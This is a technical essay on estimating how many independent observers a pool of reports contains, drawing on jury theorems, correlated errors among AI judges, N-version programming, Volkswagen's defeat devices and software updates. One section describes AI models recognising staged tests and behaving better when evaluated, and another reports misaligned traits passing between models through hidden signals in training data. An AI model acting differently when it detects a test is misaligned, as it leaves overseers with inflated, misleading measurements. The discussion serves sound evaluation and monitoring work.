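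It would be a mistake to relax the competence assumption too far. Suppose half of all problems are easy and half are difficult, and each adviser is right 99% of the time on the easy ones and 49% of the time on the difficult ones. One adviser is then right 74% of the time overall. A very large group is almost always right on the easy problems and almost always wrong on the difficult ones, so it is right only about 50% of the time, and the government would do better to ask one adviser.

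Dietrich and Spiekermann rule this out with a condition on how competence varies between problems. For every amount ε above zero, competence must equal 1/2 + ε at least as often as it equals 1/2 − ε. In the example, competence is 0.49 half the time and never 0.51, so the condition fails. If it holds, and all voters are equally competent on any given problem, larger groups are at least as reliable as smaller ones. Their reliability approaches

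P(competence above 1/2) + ½ · P(competence exactly 1/2).

If 80% of the advisers' problems are easy and 20% are difficult, the limit is 80%.

The routers meet this condition, because their competence is 95% for nine behaviours in ten and 5% for the tenth. One router correctly indicates the maker's intention 86% of the time, and a majority of three does so 89.4% of the time. No majority can do better than 90%, so three homes are almost as reliable as ten thousand.

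The theorem also changes what an operator should spend money on. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that education and deliberation can be crucial, because a large group improves only if more of its problems become easy. In Condorcet's version, educating the voters hardly matters, because a large enough group makes up for its members' weak judgment. For a camera pool, the equivalent of education would be information about the firmware.

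The 90% limit is an average over a class of behaviours, so it depends on the class. If the operator is investigating server X because somebody complained about it, the relevant class is version-wide behaviours that attract complaints, and quirks are probably more common there than among version-wide behaviours in general. If six in ten behaviours in that class were quirks, the routers would be wrong about most of them, the condition would fail, and a larger pool would do worse than a single router.

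### Cars that passed the same test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a real example of many copies of a product passing a test for the same reason. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues used portable instruments to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars as they drove on highways, in cities and over hills in California. Two of the cars also took the official test on rollers in a California Air Resources Board (CARB) laboratory. The table gives their emissions of nitrogen oxides, for which the legal limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

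| Car | Laboratory test (g/km) | Averages on the road routes (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 | 0.61 to 1.51 |
| B | 0.016 | 0.34 to 0.82 |
| C | – | 0.05 to 0.41 |

In the laboratory, cars A and B emitted about half the limit or less. On the road, car A emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, and car B 5 to 20 times. Car C, from another manufacturer, stayed near or below the limit except on the hilly route.

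The team had checked all three cars for fault codes and found none. It took the laboratory results as further confirmation that cars A and B were "operating as intended". It also considered innocent explanations for the road results, such as an undersized catalyst, and warned that three cars were too few for general conclusions.

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company had sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emission controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

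CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that every car sold in the country needs an EPA certificate of conformity. If all 590,000 vehicles had taken the laboratory test, presumably almost all would have passed. But a car was about equally likely to pass whether it was clean or had the software, so by Bayes' rule 590,000 passes would have revealed no more about emissions on the road than a few did. Measuring two cars under different conditions revealed far more.

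Pooled road measurements would have accurately shown how these cars typically behaved, because most of them emitted too much in normal driving. Each car would also have matched the others. Only a comparison with the legal limit, which came from outside the pool, could show that the typical behaviour was unacceptable. Somebody had designed the cars to behave this way, so it would have been true that the maker intended it, but that would not have excused it.

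*How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains how the software could recognise a test. The official test follows a fixed, public schedule of speeds. The American one lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. The engine computer compared measurements such as time and distance with this schedule. The team searched 926 firmware files for the Volkswagen mechanism and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them, spanning eight years.

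Contag and colleagues also found a simpler, timer-based defeat device in the Fiat 500X. Volkswagen and Fiat both bought the engine computer and its software from Bosch, then set the software's parameters for each model of car. The team reports strong evidence that Bosch created both devices and that the carmakers enabled them. An analyst who compared a Volkswagen with a Fiat for a second opinion would therefore have compared two products with software from the same supplier.

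### AI models that recognise a test

A test of an AI model can have the same weakness. The model receives the test as text, and staged cases often look different from ordinary work. The customer may be called "Test User", the files may be unusually tidy, or the question may come from a published collection. If a model behaves better when it recognises such signs, every copy with the same weights will tend to do so, and recognition becomes a common cause of their good results.

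Suppose 200 organisations make a call to another program fail on purpose and check whether the model mentions it. The model recognises 80% of these staged failures and mentions 99% of them. It mentions only 70% of the failures that it takes to be real. The organisations will find a rate of

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 93%,

while users in ordinary work see 70%. More organisations would only estimate the 93% more precisely.

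A pool that watches ordinary work has an advantage here because it resembles the road measurements more than the laboratory test. It loses this advantage when it relies on planted cases, where the model may behave atypically. The operator can compare staged failures with failures that happened by themselves. With 200 of each, the difference between 93% and 70% would be about six standard errors and easy to detect. But it wouldn't prove that the model recognised the test, since staged failures may just be more obvious.

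The company that runs the model could also cause differences. A project such as LiveNerf repeats its questions daily, and the company could recognise that pattern even if the model couldn't. It could then send those requests to a better version of the model. Testing from many accounts with varied questions would make the tests harder to recognise.

### Traits that models inherit from other models

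An operator who worries about a quirk in one model's weights might check whether a different model behaves the same way. Agreement would be good evidence that the behaviour isn't an accident if the two models were unrelated, but models with different names can have a common origin. Research since 2025 has also found that traits can pass from one model to another in ways that are hard to see.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports the same effect for broadly misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of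 that article (2026), students of a misaligned teacher produced harmful answers even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Reading the training data may not reveal what a model will inherit from it. A developer who found only numbers in the data would have no reason to suspect that it could pass on a preference for owls. Records of which model generated the data could be more useful than a search of its contents.

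A common base model (the model developers start from before further training) seems to matter a great deal. In their 2025 announcement, Cloud and colleagues wrote that the effect occurs only when teacher and student have the same base. The Japanese summary has the weaker claim that it occurs mainly when they are the same model. Either way, the effect is most likely in a pool that includes several customised versions of one base model.

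It is less clear how far these results extend. Nature Asia notes that the mechanism is unknown and that the traits were simple ones, such as favourite animals and trees. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added numbers instead of all the model's weights. The paper lists earlier successful transfers in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, but says that student models inherit the trait only sometimes. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so outsiders can't easily tell whether LoRA explains those cases. If it does, the training method is another thing to compare between models.

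A trait may also change when a model inherits it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training on one trait also strengthens related traits, which form clear clusters. Similar traits strengthen together early in training and become more distinct later. Two descendants of one teacher could therefore have related but not identical habits, and a search for identical quirks would miss the connection.

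Bayes' rule shows how much a common origin can matter. Take a behaviour of model A with a 10% chance of being an accident, and suppose that a second model, B, behaves in the same way. If the behaviour is deliberate in A, assume that B would also have it 80% of the time. If it is an accident in A, the probability depends on how the models are related:

| Relation of model B to model A | Chance that B shares an accident of A | Chance of an accident in A after B agrees |
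|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 2% | 0.3% |
| Trained on A's output, with the same base | 60% | 7.7% |
| Identical copy | 100% | 10% or more |

The 2% and 60% are illustrative, but the exact values don't matter much to the finding that testing an unrelated model almost settles the question while testing a close relative barely changes the answer. An identical copy also shares all of A's deliberate behaviour, which gives exactly 10%. The higher figure, 12%, would apply if B shared that behaviour only 80% of the time. Even models from different companies may make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, so their independence has to be measured.

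Training can also spread a habit among one company's products, as happened with OpenAI's goblin metaphors. Answers with and without the "Nerdy" personality would have agreed, but that agreement would not have been independent evidence, because both came from the same training.

### A checklist of shared layers

For each layer in the table, the operator can ask whether all the deployments share it and whether the claim is about it. Shared weights are harmless if the claim is about how those weights behave, but a shared system prompt (the standing instructions an organisation gives a model before any user writes to it) is a problem if the claim doesn't mention the prompt. The last column gives a comparison that changes the layer while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

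| Shared layer | How it can make reports agree | Comparison that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The same component fails in the same way in every unit | The same firmware on a different hardware revision |
| Firmware | Every unit has the same leftover setting or the same test-detecting code | A similar product whose software comes from another supplier |
| Weights | Every copy has the same tendencies | A model with a different base, from another developer |
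| Training data | Models with different names learn the same habit, perhaps from one teacher's output | A model with documented and separate data sources |
| System prompt | Organisations copy the same instructions | The same weights with different instructions |
| Provider | One company applies the same filters or hidden instructions for all its customers | The same weights on another company's computers, where the licence allows it |
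| Test questions | All testers use the same recognisable questions or the same faulty answer key | New questions, and cases from ordinary work |

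## Estimating how many independent observers the pool contains

A list of shared layers shows possible common causes of error, but not how strong they are. A thousand routers running the same monitoring program are worth nearly a thousand independent observers if the program causes few of their errors, but may be worth only two or three if it causes most of them. Estimates of the number of independent observers usually start with how often pairs of observers are wrong about the same cases.

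### The effective number of observers

Suppose two observers judge the same set of cases. Let w₁ and w₂ be the shares of cases that each gets wrong, and w₁₂ the share that both get wrong. The correlation of their errors is

r = (w₁₂ − w₁w₂) / √(w₁(1 − w₁) · w₂(1 − w₂)).

The correlation r between two observers' errors is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. Two independent observers who are each wrong 20% of the time are both wrong on 4% of cases. If they are both wrong on 5.6%, then r = (0.056 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.1. Few people would notice the difference between 4% and 5.6% by looking at the reports.

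In a pool of n observers, suppose that each has error rate w and that every pair has correlation r. The share of wrong reports then varies from case to case with variance

(w(1 − w)/n) · (1 + (n − 1)r).

The first factor is the variance for independent observers. The second comes from the covariances between pairs, which make the whole pool swing together. A smaller pool of independent observers would have the same variance if its size were

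effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This formula comes from survey statistics, where people who live in the same neighbourhood or household give similar answers. At r = 0.1, 1,000 observers count as 1,000/100.9, or about 10, independent observers.

| Observers in the pool | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
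| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| No limit | no limit | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

The pool's effective number of independent observers cannot exceed 1/r, however large the pool grows. At r = 0.1, the first hundred observers provide 9.2 of the possible 10, so recruiting another 900 is hardly worth the money.

### Why the correlation doesn't fix the majority's accuracy

The formula is exact for the variance of an average, but the accuracy of a majority vote depends on how often more than half of the observers are wrong at once. Pools with the same correlation can differ greatly in how often this happens.

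*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example with three advisers who are each right 70% of the time, shown as panel A in the table. Panel B has the same individual accuracy and the same correlation of about 0.52, but its errors are distributed differently.

| Advisers who are right | Independent | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
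| All three | 34.3% | 50% | 60% |
| Two | 44.1% | 30% | 0% |
| One | 18.9% | 0% | 30% |
| None | 2.7% | 20% | 10% |
| Majority right | 78.4% | 80% | 60% |

The effective number is about 1.5 for both panels, but panel A's majority is slightly more accurate than that of three independent advisers, while panel B's is less accurate than a single adviser. When panel A's majority is wrong, all three advisers are wrong, so its errors are concentrated in few cases. Panel B's majority is often wrong by only one vote, so the same number of individual errors produces more wrong verdicts.

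These panels are contrived, and the effective number is a fair guide for many kinds of dependence. But it is safer to use it as a warning about the size of a pool than to trust the result of putting it into Condorcet's formula.

### Users who read the same complaint

Suppose someone posts a complaint that the new version of an AI model hides failed calls, and a survey then asks users whether it does. Some users repeat what they read, and the others rely on their own experience. Jury theorists call a source like this complaint an opinion leader, meaning that it influences the voters but has no vote itself.

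In the standard model, each user follows the opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges independently. The leader and a user's own judgement are each right with probability p. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that the correlation between any two users' reports is then r = π², because two reports are linked only if both users follow the leader, which happens with probability π × π.

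If p = 0.6 and 30% of users repeat the complaint, the correlation is only 0.09 and the effective number can reach 11. A majority of eleven independent users would be right 75% of the time. But the majority of a very large pool is right only 60% of the time, no more often than the complaint itself. If the complaint is wrong, each user is right with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the majority is almost certain to be wrong. If the complaint is right, that probability rises to 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72, and the majority is almost certain to be right.

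If only 15% of users repeat the complaint, the effective number understates the majority's accuracy. It can't exceed 44, which implies that the majority is right no more than about 91% of the time. But even when the complaint is wrong, each user is right with probability 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51, so the probability that the majority is right still approaches 1 as the pool grows. This holds as long as the share of users who repeat the complaint, π, is below 1 − 1/(2p), which is one in six here.

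Krishna Ladha, in work from the 1990s, took a more general approach. According to Karge, Ladha's jury theorem allows correlated votes as long as the average correlation stays within a limit, whatever produces it. For a large pool of equally competent voters, a standard inequality for the tails of a distribution gives a limit of this kind. The majority is sure to be more accurate than one voter if

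r < (1 − 1/(2p))².

The right-hand side is 0.03 at p = 0.6, 0.14 at p = 0.8 and 0.20 at p = 0.9. This limit is the square of the opinion-leader threshold. Just above the limit, an opinion leader can reduce the majority's accuracy to that of a single voter, so relaxing it requires knowing more about how the votes depend on one another.

A pool operator can reduce this kind of influence by collecting reports before publishing any of them, or by asking users whether they had read about the problem. Automatic reports avoid it entirely, since a router's report doesn't depend on what users have read, but they bring back the common causes in the monitoring program.

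### Measured correlations between AI judges

Operators increasingly use AI models as observers, and researchers have directly measured the dependence between them. The sentence-comparison test in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven families, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common human label.

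The average correlation of errors was 0.39, so the effective number was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. No number of judges with this correlation could exceed 2.6. In 51 of the pairs all nine models were wrong, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The results were similar for other tasks:

| Task | Effective number | Majority of nine | Best single model | Prediction for independent judges |
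|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between sentences (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Relation between sentences (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| More plausible explanation | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two answers | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The answer key may explain some of this. If people split 55 to 45 on a pair of sentences, nine models that all prefer the minority reading are not obviously wrong. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.7. Differences in difficulty also explained little of the gap between the majority and the prediction. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly lowered the effective number, to 1.9.

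Choosing models from different companies added only a little independence in this panel. Two models from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. A panel with the best model from each family had an effective number of 1.9, lower than the full panel's.

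Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied many more models and used a different measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

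This measure can't replace r in the formula. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong observers always give the same answer, so the measure would be 100% even if they erred independently. It matters when there are many possible answers, because errors that scatter over several options are easier to outvote.

Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they shared neither company nor architecture. The models in both studies are older than today's best, but this pattern gives little reason to expect better models to be more independent.

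*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test, in which fifteen models answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting does not help. The average model in their test was right on about 75% of questions, and the majority beat eleven of the fifteen models. That is a real gain if nobody knows in advance which model is best, although a majority of fifteen independent models of average accuracy would have reached about 98%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, and they infer from this that the group collectively knows the answers. But fifteen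 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer about 98.7% of the time, so the figure is very weak evidence of collective knowledge.

### Correlations that depend on the truth

One value of r per panel may still be too few, since r may depend on which answer is correct. Suppose that AI judges either approve or reject an agent's work. If the work is good, their errors may be scattered, since each judge objects to something different, but if it is bad and looks convincing, the same false detail may deceive all of them.

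In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) estimated error correlations separately for good and bad items. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, which involved checking mathematical solutions, computer programs, answers that might be popular misconceptions, and claims that had to be compared with evidence. Each vote approved or rejected one item already known to be good or bad.

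Their model gives each judge a hidden score, part of which all judges share, and a judge approves an item if the score falls below a cutoff. For openly available models from different families, the correlation ρ between hidden scores averaged 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. ρ is larger than r because a hidden score contains more information than a yes or no. For judges who are right 80% of the time, ρ = 0.6 corresponds to an r of about 0.37, close to the figure for the nine judges.

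In this model, the error rate of an unlimited majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6 this is about 14%. A single judge is wrong 20% of the time, so infinitely many judges would remove less than a third of the errors. Asking the same model several times was almost useless. The median correlation between repeated answers was 1.00, and a majority of three barely changed the results.

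The two averages, 0.58 and 0.60, are nearly equal, but the estimates differed more for particular pairs and tasks. Li and Hai used the estimates to choose how many approvals a committee should require, given the loss from each of the two kinds of error, and tested the choice on new items. On their scale, a simple majority had a loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold as if the judges were independent lowered it to 52.50, and including the correlations lowered it to 50.77. So most of the reduction came from taking the losses from each kind of error into account, though the correlations changed the chosen threshold in about 41% of cases.

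### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers debated this about human programmers forty years ago. In N-version programming, several teams write a program for the same task without contact, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. Engineers hoped that programmers who worked separately would make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 tests. The researchers then ran it on a million further inputs and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

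Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that this would have happened about 126 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from different universities failed on the same inputs, so having the same teachers can't be the whole explanation. One Virginia program and one from California failed together on 325 inputs, where chance would have produced about two. The correlation of their errors was about 0.22. One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The angle between such points can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. They made this mistake because some parts of a problem are easy to get wrong, not because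 they had copied it or been given faulty instructions.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who was a leading advocate of the method, and several former students criticised the "casual programming process" and the use of classroom programmers. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults, and said their own experiments had found few identical faults.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA experiments had counted faults but never tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't show whether failures are independent. They added that a NASA group had tested 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one their critics recommended, and had also rejected independence. That replication is their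 best argument because it doesn't depend on who was right about the students.

Voting did reduce failures in the experiment, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that it was useless. In the reply they give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for a group of three, so voting reduced failures by a factor of about 17. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have reduced them by a factor of more than 600.

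The question has become practical again because AI models make extra versions cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. An operator could have an AI model write ten different monitoring programs and assign them to different homes. That would keep one program's accidental bugs from affecting every home, but the programs could easily share blind spots because the same model wrote them all.

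### When unanimity should lower confidence

If observers are fallible and independent, some should disagree, so perfect agreement can be a sign that something other than independent observation produced the reports. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, work this out for witnesses trying to identify the culprit in a police line-up.

They take from earlier experiments that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13.3% of the time. They then suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, for instance because only the suspect matches the description. In a biased line-up each witness picks the suspect with probability 0.9, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and all n witnesses pick the suspect, Bayes' rule gives

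P(guilty) = (0.99 · 0.52ⁿ + 0.01 · 0.9ⁿ) / (0.99 · (0.52ⁿ + 0.133ⁿ) + 0.02 · 0.9ⁿ).

| Unanimous witnesses | Probability of guilt | If no line-up were ever biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 80% |
| 2 | 92% | 94% |
| 3 | 94% | 98% |
| 5 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 59% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 50% | almost 100% |

The probability that the suspect is guilty is highest when three witnesses agree, and it never reaches 95%. Ten honest witnesses would all pick a guilty suspect only about once in 700 line-ups, so when ten do agree, bias is the more likely explanation. Gunn and colleagues mention a rule of ancient Jewish law with the same effect, under which a defendant went free if all the judges condemned him.

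Unanimity counts against a claim only if a hidden fault would produce it more often than the truth would. A fault in the monitoring program can do this, but a shared quirk in a camera's firmware doesn't, as the calculation for server X showed. If each router misses a real contact 5% of the time, about five in 100 should fail to report it. All 100 would report it only 0.6% of the time, so an operator who receives 100 identical reports should check whether the program is recording a contact that didn't happen.

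Li and Hai reach a related result for AI judges. If the judges' errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than approval by a large majority.

Unanimity is usually still evidence that an answer is correct. The nine judges all gave the same answer for 319 sentence pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% when at least one disagreed. But their unanimity justified less confidence than it would have if they were independent. The error rate on unanimous pairs was 9.1%, while the paper's figure for independent judges is about 0.02%.

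### Comparing observed with expected dissent

Sasahara and colleagues propose a test that uses the whole pattern of disagreement. They count a panel as split if there are at least two votes on each side. For K independent advisers with accuracy p, and q = 1 − p, the probability of a split is

1 − q^(K − 1) · (Kp + q) − p^(K − 1) · (Kq + p).

If 14 advisers were independent and each was right 70% of the time, the panel would split, with at least two advisers on each side, 95% of the time. An analyst can compare this figure with how often a real panel splits. In simulations where the advisers shared a hidden factor, the panel split 82.5% of the time when ρ was 0.2 and 63% when it was 0.5.

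Counting splits requires no answer key, but the analyst still needs an estimate of p. Like the Dawid–Skene method, the test can't distinguish a panel that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 30% of the time. Easy questions also reduce dissent. If half the questions have p = 0.51 and the other half p = 0.89, the average is 0.7, but independent advisers split on only 73% of the questions, and an analyst who expected 95% would wrongly suspect dependence.

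Sasahara and colleagues suggest converting a shortfall into an effective panel size, which is the number of independent advisers who would split as often as the panel does. For a simulated panel of 14 with ρ = 0.5, they get 6.6, while the correlation formula gives about 2.7. Both figures are valid, but the first matches the rate of splits and the second matches the variance of an average, so anyone who quotes an effective number should state which it is. So far only simulations support the test, so a shortfall is best treated as a reason to measure the correlation properly.

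### Measuring the correlation in a pool

To measure r, an operator needs cases with known answers, such as the planted cases also used to test competence. All the observers, or a random sample of them, have to judge the same cases.

1. Choose one type of question, such as whether the AI model's answer mentioned a failed call. Include cases where the right answer is yes and cases where it is no, and analyse the two separately.
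2. For each case, record the share of observers who were wrong.
3. Calculate the average error rate w and the variance of that share from case to case. If error rates are similar, the effective number is w(1 − w) divided by this variance.
4. Group the observers by what they share, such as the monitoring program, the AI model or the source of their information. Compare correlations within and between groups.
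5. Check how often the majority was right on these cases, because the correlation alone doesn't determine it.

With the third step, the operator doesn't have to compare all 499,500 pairs of observers in a pool of 1,000. If observers are wrong 20% of the time on average, and the share of wrong reports has a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points, the variance is 0.016 and the effective number of independent observers is 0.16/0.016 = 10.

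Mixing types of question would distort the estimate. Suppose observers err on 5% of easy questions and 35% of hard ones, and their errors are uncorrelated within each type. With equal numbers of each, the correlation between their errors in the combined data would be 0.14, which would wrongly imply that no pool can be worth more than about seven independent observers.

Grouping shows where new observers would be most useful. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 between routers with the same monitoring program and 0.02 between routers with different programs.

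| Pool | Number of routers | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 programs, 1 router each | 5 | 4.6 |
| 5 programs, 10 routers each | 50 | 11 |
| 5 programs, 200 routers each | 1,000 | 13 |
| 10 programs, 5 routers each | 50 | 16 |

Fifty routers running ten different programs between them provide more independent observers than a thousand running five, but the operator still has to measure whether routers with different programs make different errors. The maker's name is a poor guide to which errors AI judges share.

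The estimate requires more cases when observers err less often. For the nine judges, who were wrong about a third of the time, it settled after roughly 200 cases. An observer who is wrong 1% of the time makes about two errors in 200 cases, far too few to reveal whether observers' errors coincide.

Without known answers, an operator can measure agreement but can't tell shared knowledge from shared error. Two observers with accuracy p and error correlation r agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

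1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − r).

If two observers agree 82% of the time, they could be independent and each right 90% of the time. They could also each be right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.57 between their errors. More reports of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations. For claims about what a maker intended, the operator may know the right answers only for behaviour that the maker has disclosed, and observers may err differently on other behaviour.

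Known cases also reveal only the errors they trigger. All 27 of Knight and Leveson's programs had passed 200 tests before the experiment began. At their average failure rate, another 200 inputs would most likely have caused no failures in a given program, and the operator would have had no errors from which to calculate a correlation.

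## Keeping the baseline valid through software updates

Measurements of how often observers err, and how often they err together, apply to the software running at the time. Suppose the maker of the smart camera releases firmware that sends motion alerts through a new server, Y. Of 1,000 cameras in the pool, ten install it on the first day. Their routers report a server that no other router has recorded, just as they would if someone had hacked ten cameras. Some weeks later, 500 cameras contact Y and 500 don't. Eventually 950 have the update, and the 50 that never changed now differ from the majority.

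The counts would be the same if Y had been left in by mistake after the maker's own tests, because an update spreads faults and improvements equally fast.

### A baseline that mixes two versions

Take the AI model that sometimes hides failed calls. Let a be the rate at which the old version hides them, b the rate for the new version, and u the share of organisations that have updated. If all organisations make similar numbers of calls, the rate in the pool is

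u · b + (1 − u) · a.

If an update raises the rate from 2% to 20% and 30% of organisations have installed it, the pool's rate is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%, which describes neither version. An organisation with the new version has almost three times the pool's rate, although its copy behaves like every other updated copy. An organisation with the old version could have a fault that more than triples its rate, to 7%, and still be below the pool's rate.

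The average also rises gradually from 2% to 20% as the update spreads, even though each organisation's rate jumps only once, on the day it updates. An analyst who plots the average might wrongly conclude that the model is slowly getting worse.

The spread between organisations can reveal the mixture. Suppose each organisation records 100 failed calls. If they all had a true rate of 7.4%, their recorded rates would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. If 30% of the organisations had a true rate of 20% and the rest had a true rate of 2%, the standard deviation would be about 8.6 points.

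For a list of allowed behaviours, the outcome depends on the threshold. Suppose a pool keeps recounting its reports without separating versions, and some entries belong to only one version:

| Threshold | New entries join when the updated share passes | Old entries drop out when it reaches | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 75% | The list has both |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | The list switches over |
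| 75% | 75% | 25% | The list has neither |

A low threshold makes the baseline too permissive for much of the rollout, but a high one is worse for owners because the baseline temporarily excludes behaviour that each version needs.

### Waiting for the majority or branching by version

In *SERENIoT*, each router blocks a new connection until about half of the routers in its group have recorded it. Blocked attempts count towards that half, but until it is reached, the owner of an updated camera gets no motion alerts. Thomasset and Barrera acknowledge this drawback and suggest that waiting for the majority may be safer. They also note that researchers had not yet measured how fast home devices receive updates. If 5% of the remaining cameras update each day, the first owners to update wait about 14 days for alerts. At 1% a day they wait 71 days, and if fewer than half of all cameras ever update,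 alerts never work on the updated ones.

Thomasset and Barrera may add an override that clears what the system has learned about a device and treats the device as new, which would probably put it in a different group. A camera sold with the new firmware gets this treatment automatically if it contacts Y during its first minute. Two cameras with identical firmware could have different allow lists because one owner updated an old camera and the other bought a new one.

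Owners who update late or not at all lose no functions, because the list of allowed servers only grows. But the growing list weakens security for everyone. If a camera starts with three servers and each of ten updates replaces two of them with new ones, the list ends up with 23 servers, of which a fully updated camera uses three. If the maker lets an abandoned domain name lapse, an attacker who registers it could control a destination that the routers still allow.

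Thomasset and Barrera leave the removal of old entries to future work, but mention deleting entries for behaviour that most devices no longer show. This would shorten the list but harm late adopters, since routers could block the old server while 49% of cameras still needed it.

Mirsky and colleagues, whose agents model a program's jumps in memory, propose a separate branch of the chain for each software version. Every block carries a version number. When a block for a new version fills up, the chain forks, and each device follows the longest chain for its own version. Devices that update late or never can then keep a model that fits their software.

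Early adopters no longer have to wait for a majority, but they need enough other updated devices to fill a block. With blocks of 10,000 models, the smallest size the team expects in practice, a product with a million units fills its first block when 1% have updated, while a product with 8,000 units can never fill one. An updated device also has to learn its model from scratch. Under the published procedure, an agent doesn't add jumps to its model while it classifies recent behaviour as abnormal, so an agent that kept its old model could go on raising alarms without learning the new behaviour. The agent raises no alarms during the new learning period. The branch is also small at this stage, so an attacker needs to infect fewer devices to control a given share of it.

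Devices that update late still have a model that suits their software, though their branch may stop filling blocks as other devices leave it. This does little harm while the software stays the same. Devices that never update are at greater risk, because old software often has publicly known flaws and attackers may take over most of the devices that remain.

Branching is the better design for a claim about typical behaviour, because such a claim applies to one software version. But it is only a proposal, since the experiments on 48 Raspberry Pis did not test it with an update. It also depends on correct version numbers. An agent inside a device can usually read the version number, but a router often can't, and a hacked device can report a false one.

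### What one firmware upgrade did to a learned profile

In *Detecting Behavioral Change of IoT Devices using Clustering-Based Network Traffic Modeling*, Sivanathan, Habibi Gharakheili and Sivaraman built profiles of twelve home devices from a month of traffic. Every minute, their program calculates 64 numbers for a device, such as average packet sizes and data rates over several time spans, and checks whether they fall within a cluster of values from the training month. A consistency score between 0.01 and 0.99 rises with each match and falls with each mismatch. From 0.5, the score takes 12 hours of matches to reach 0.99 but only 1.5 hours of mismatches to reach 0.01.

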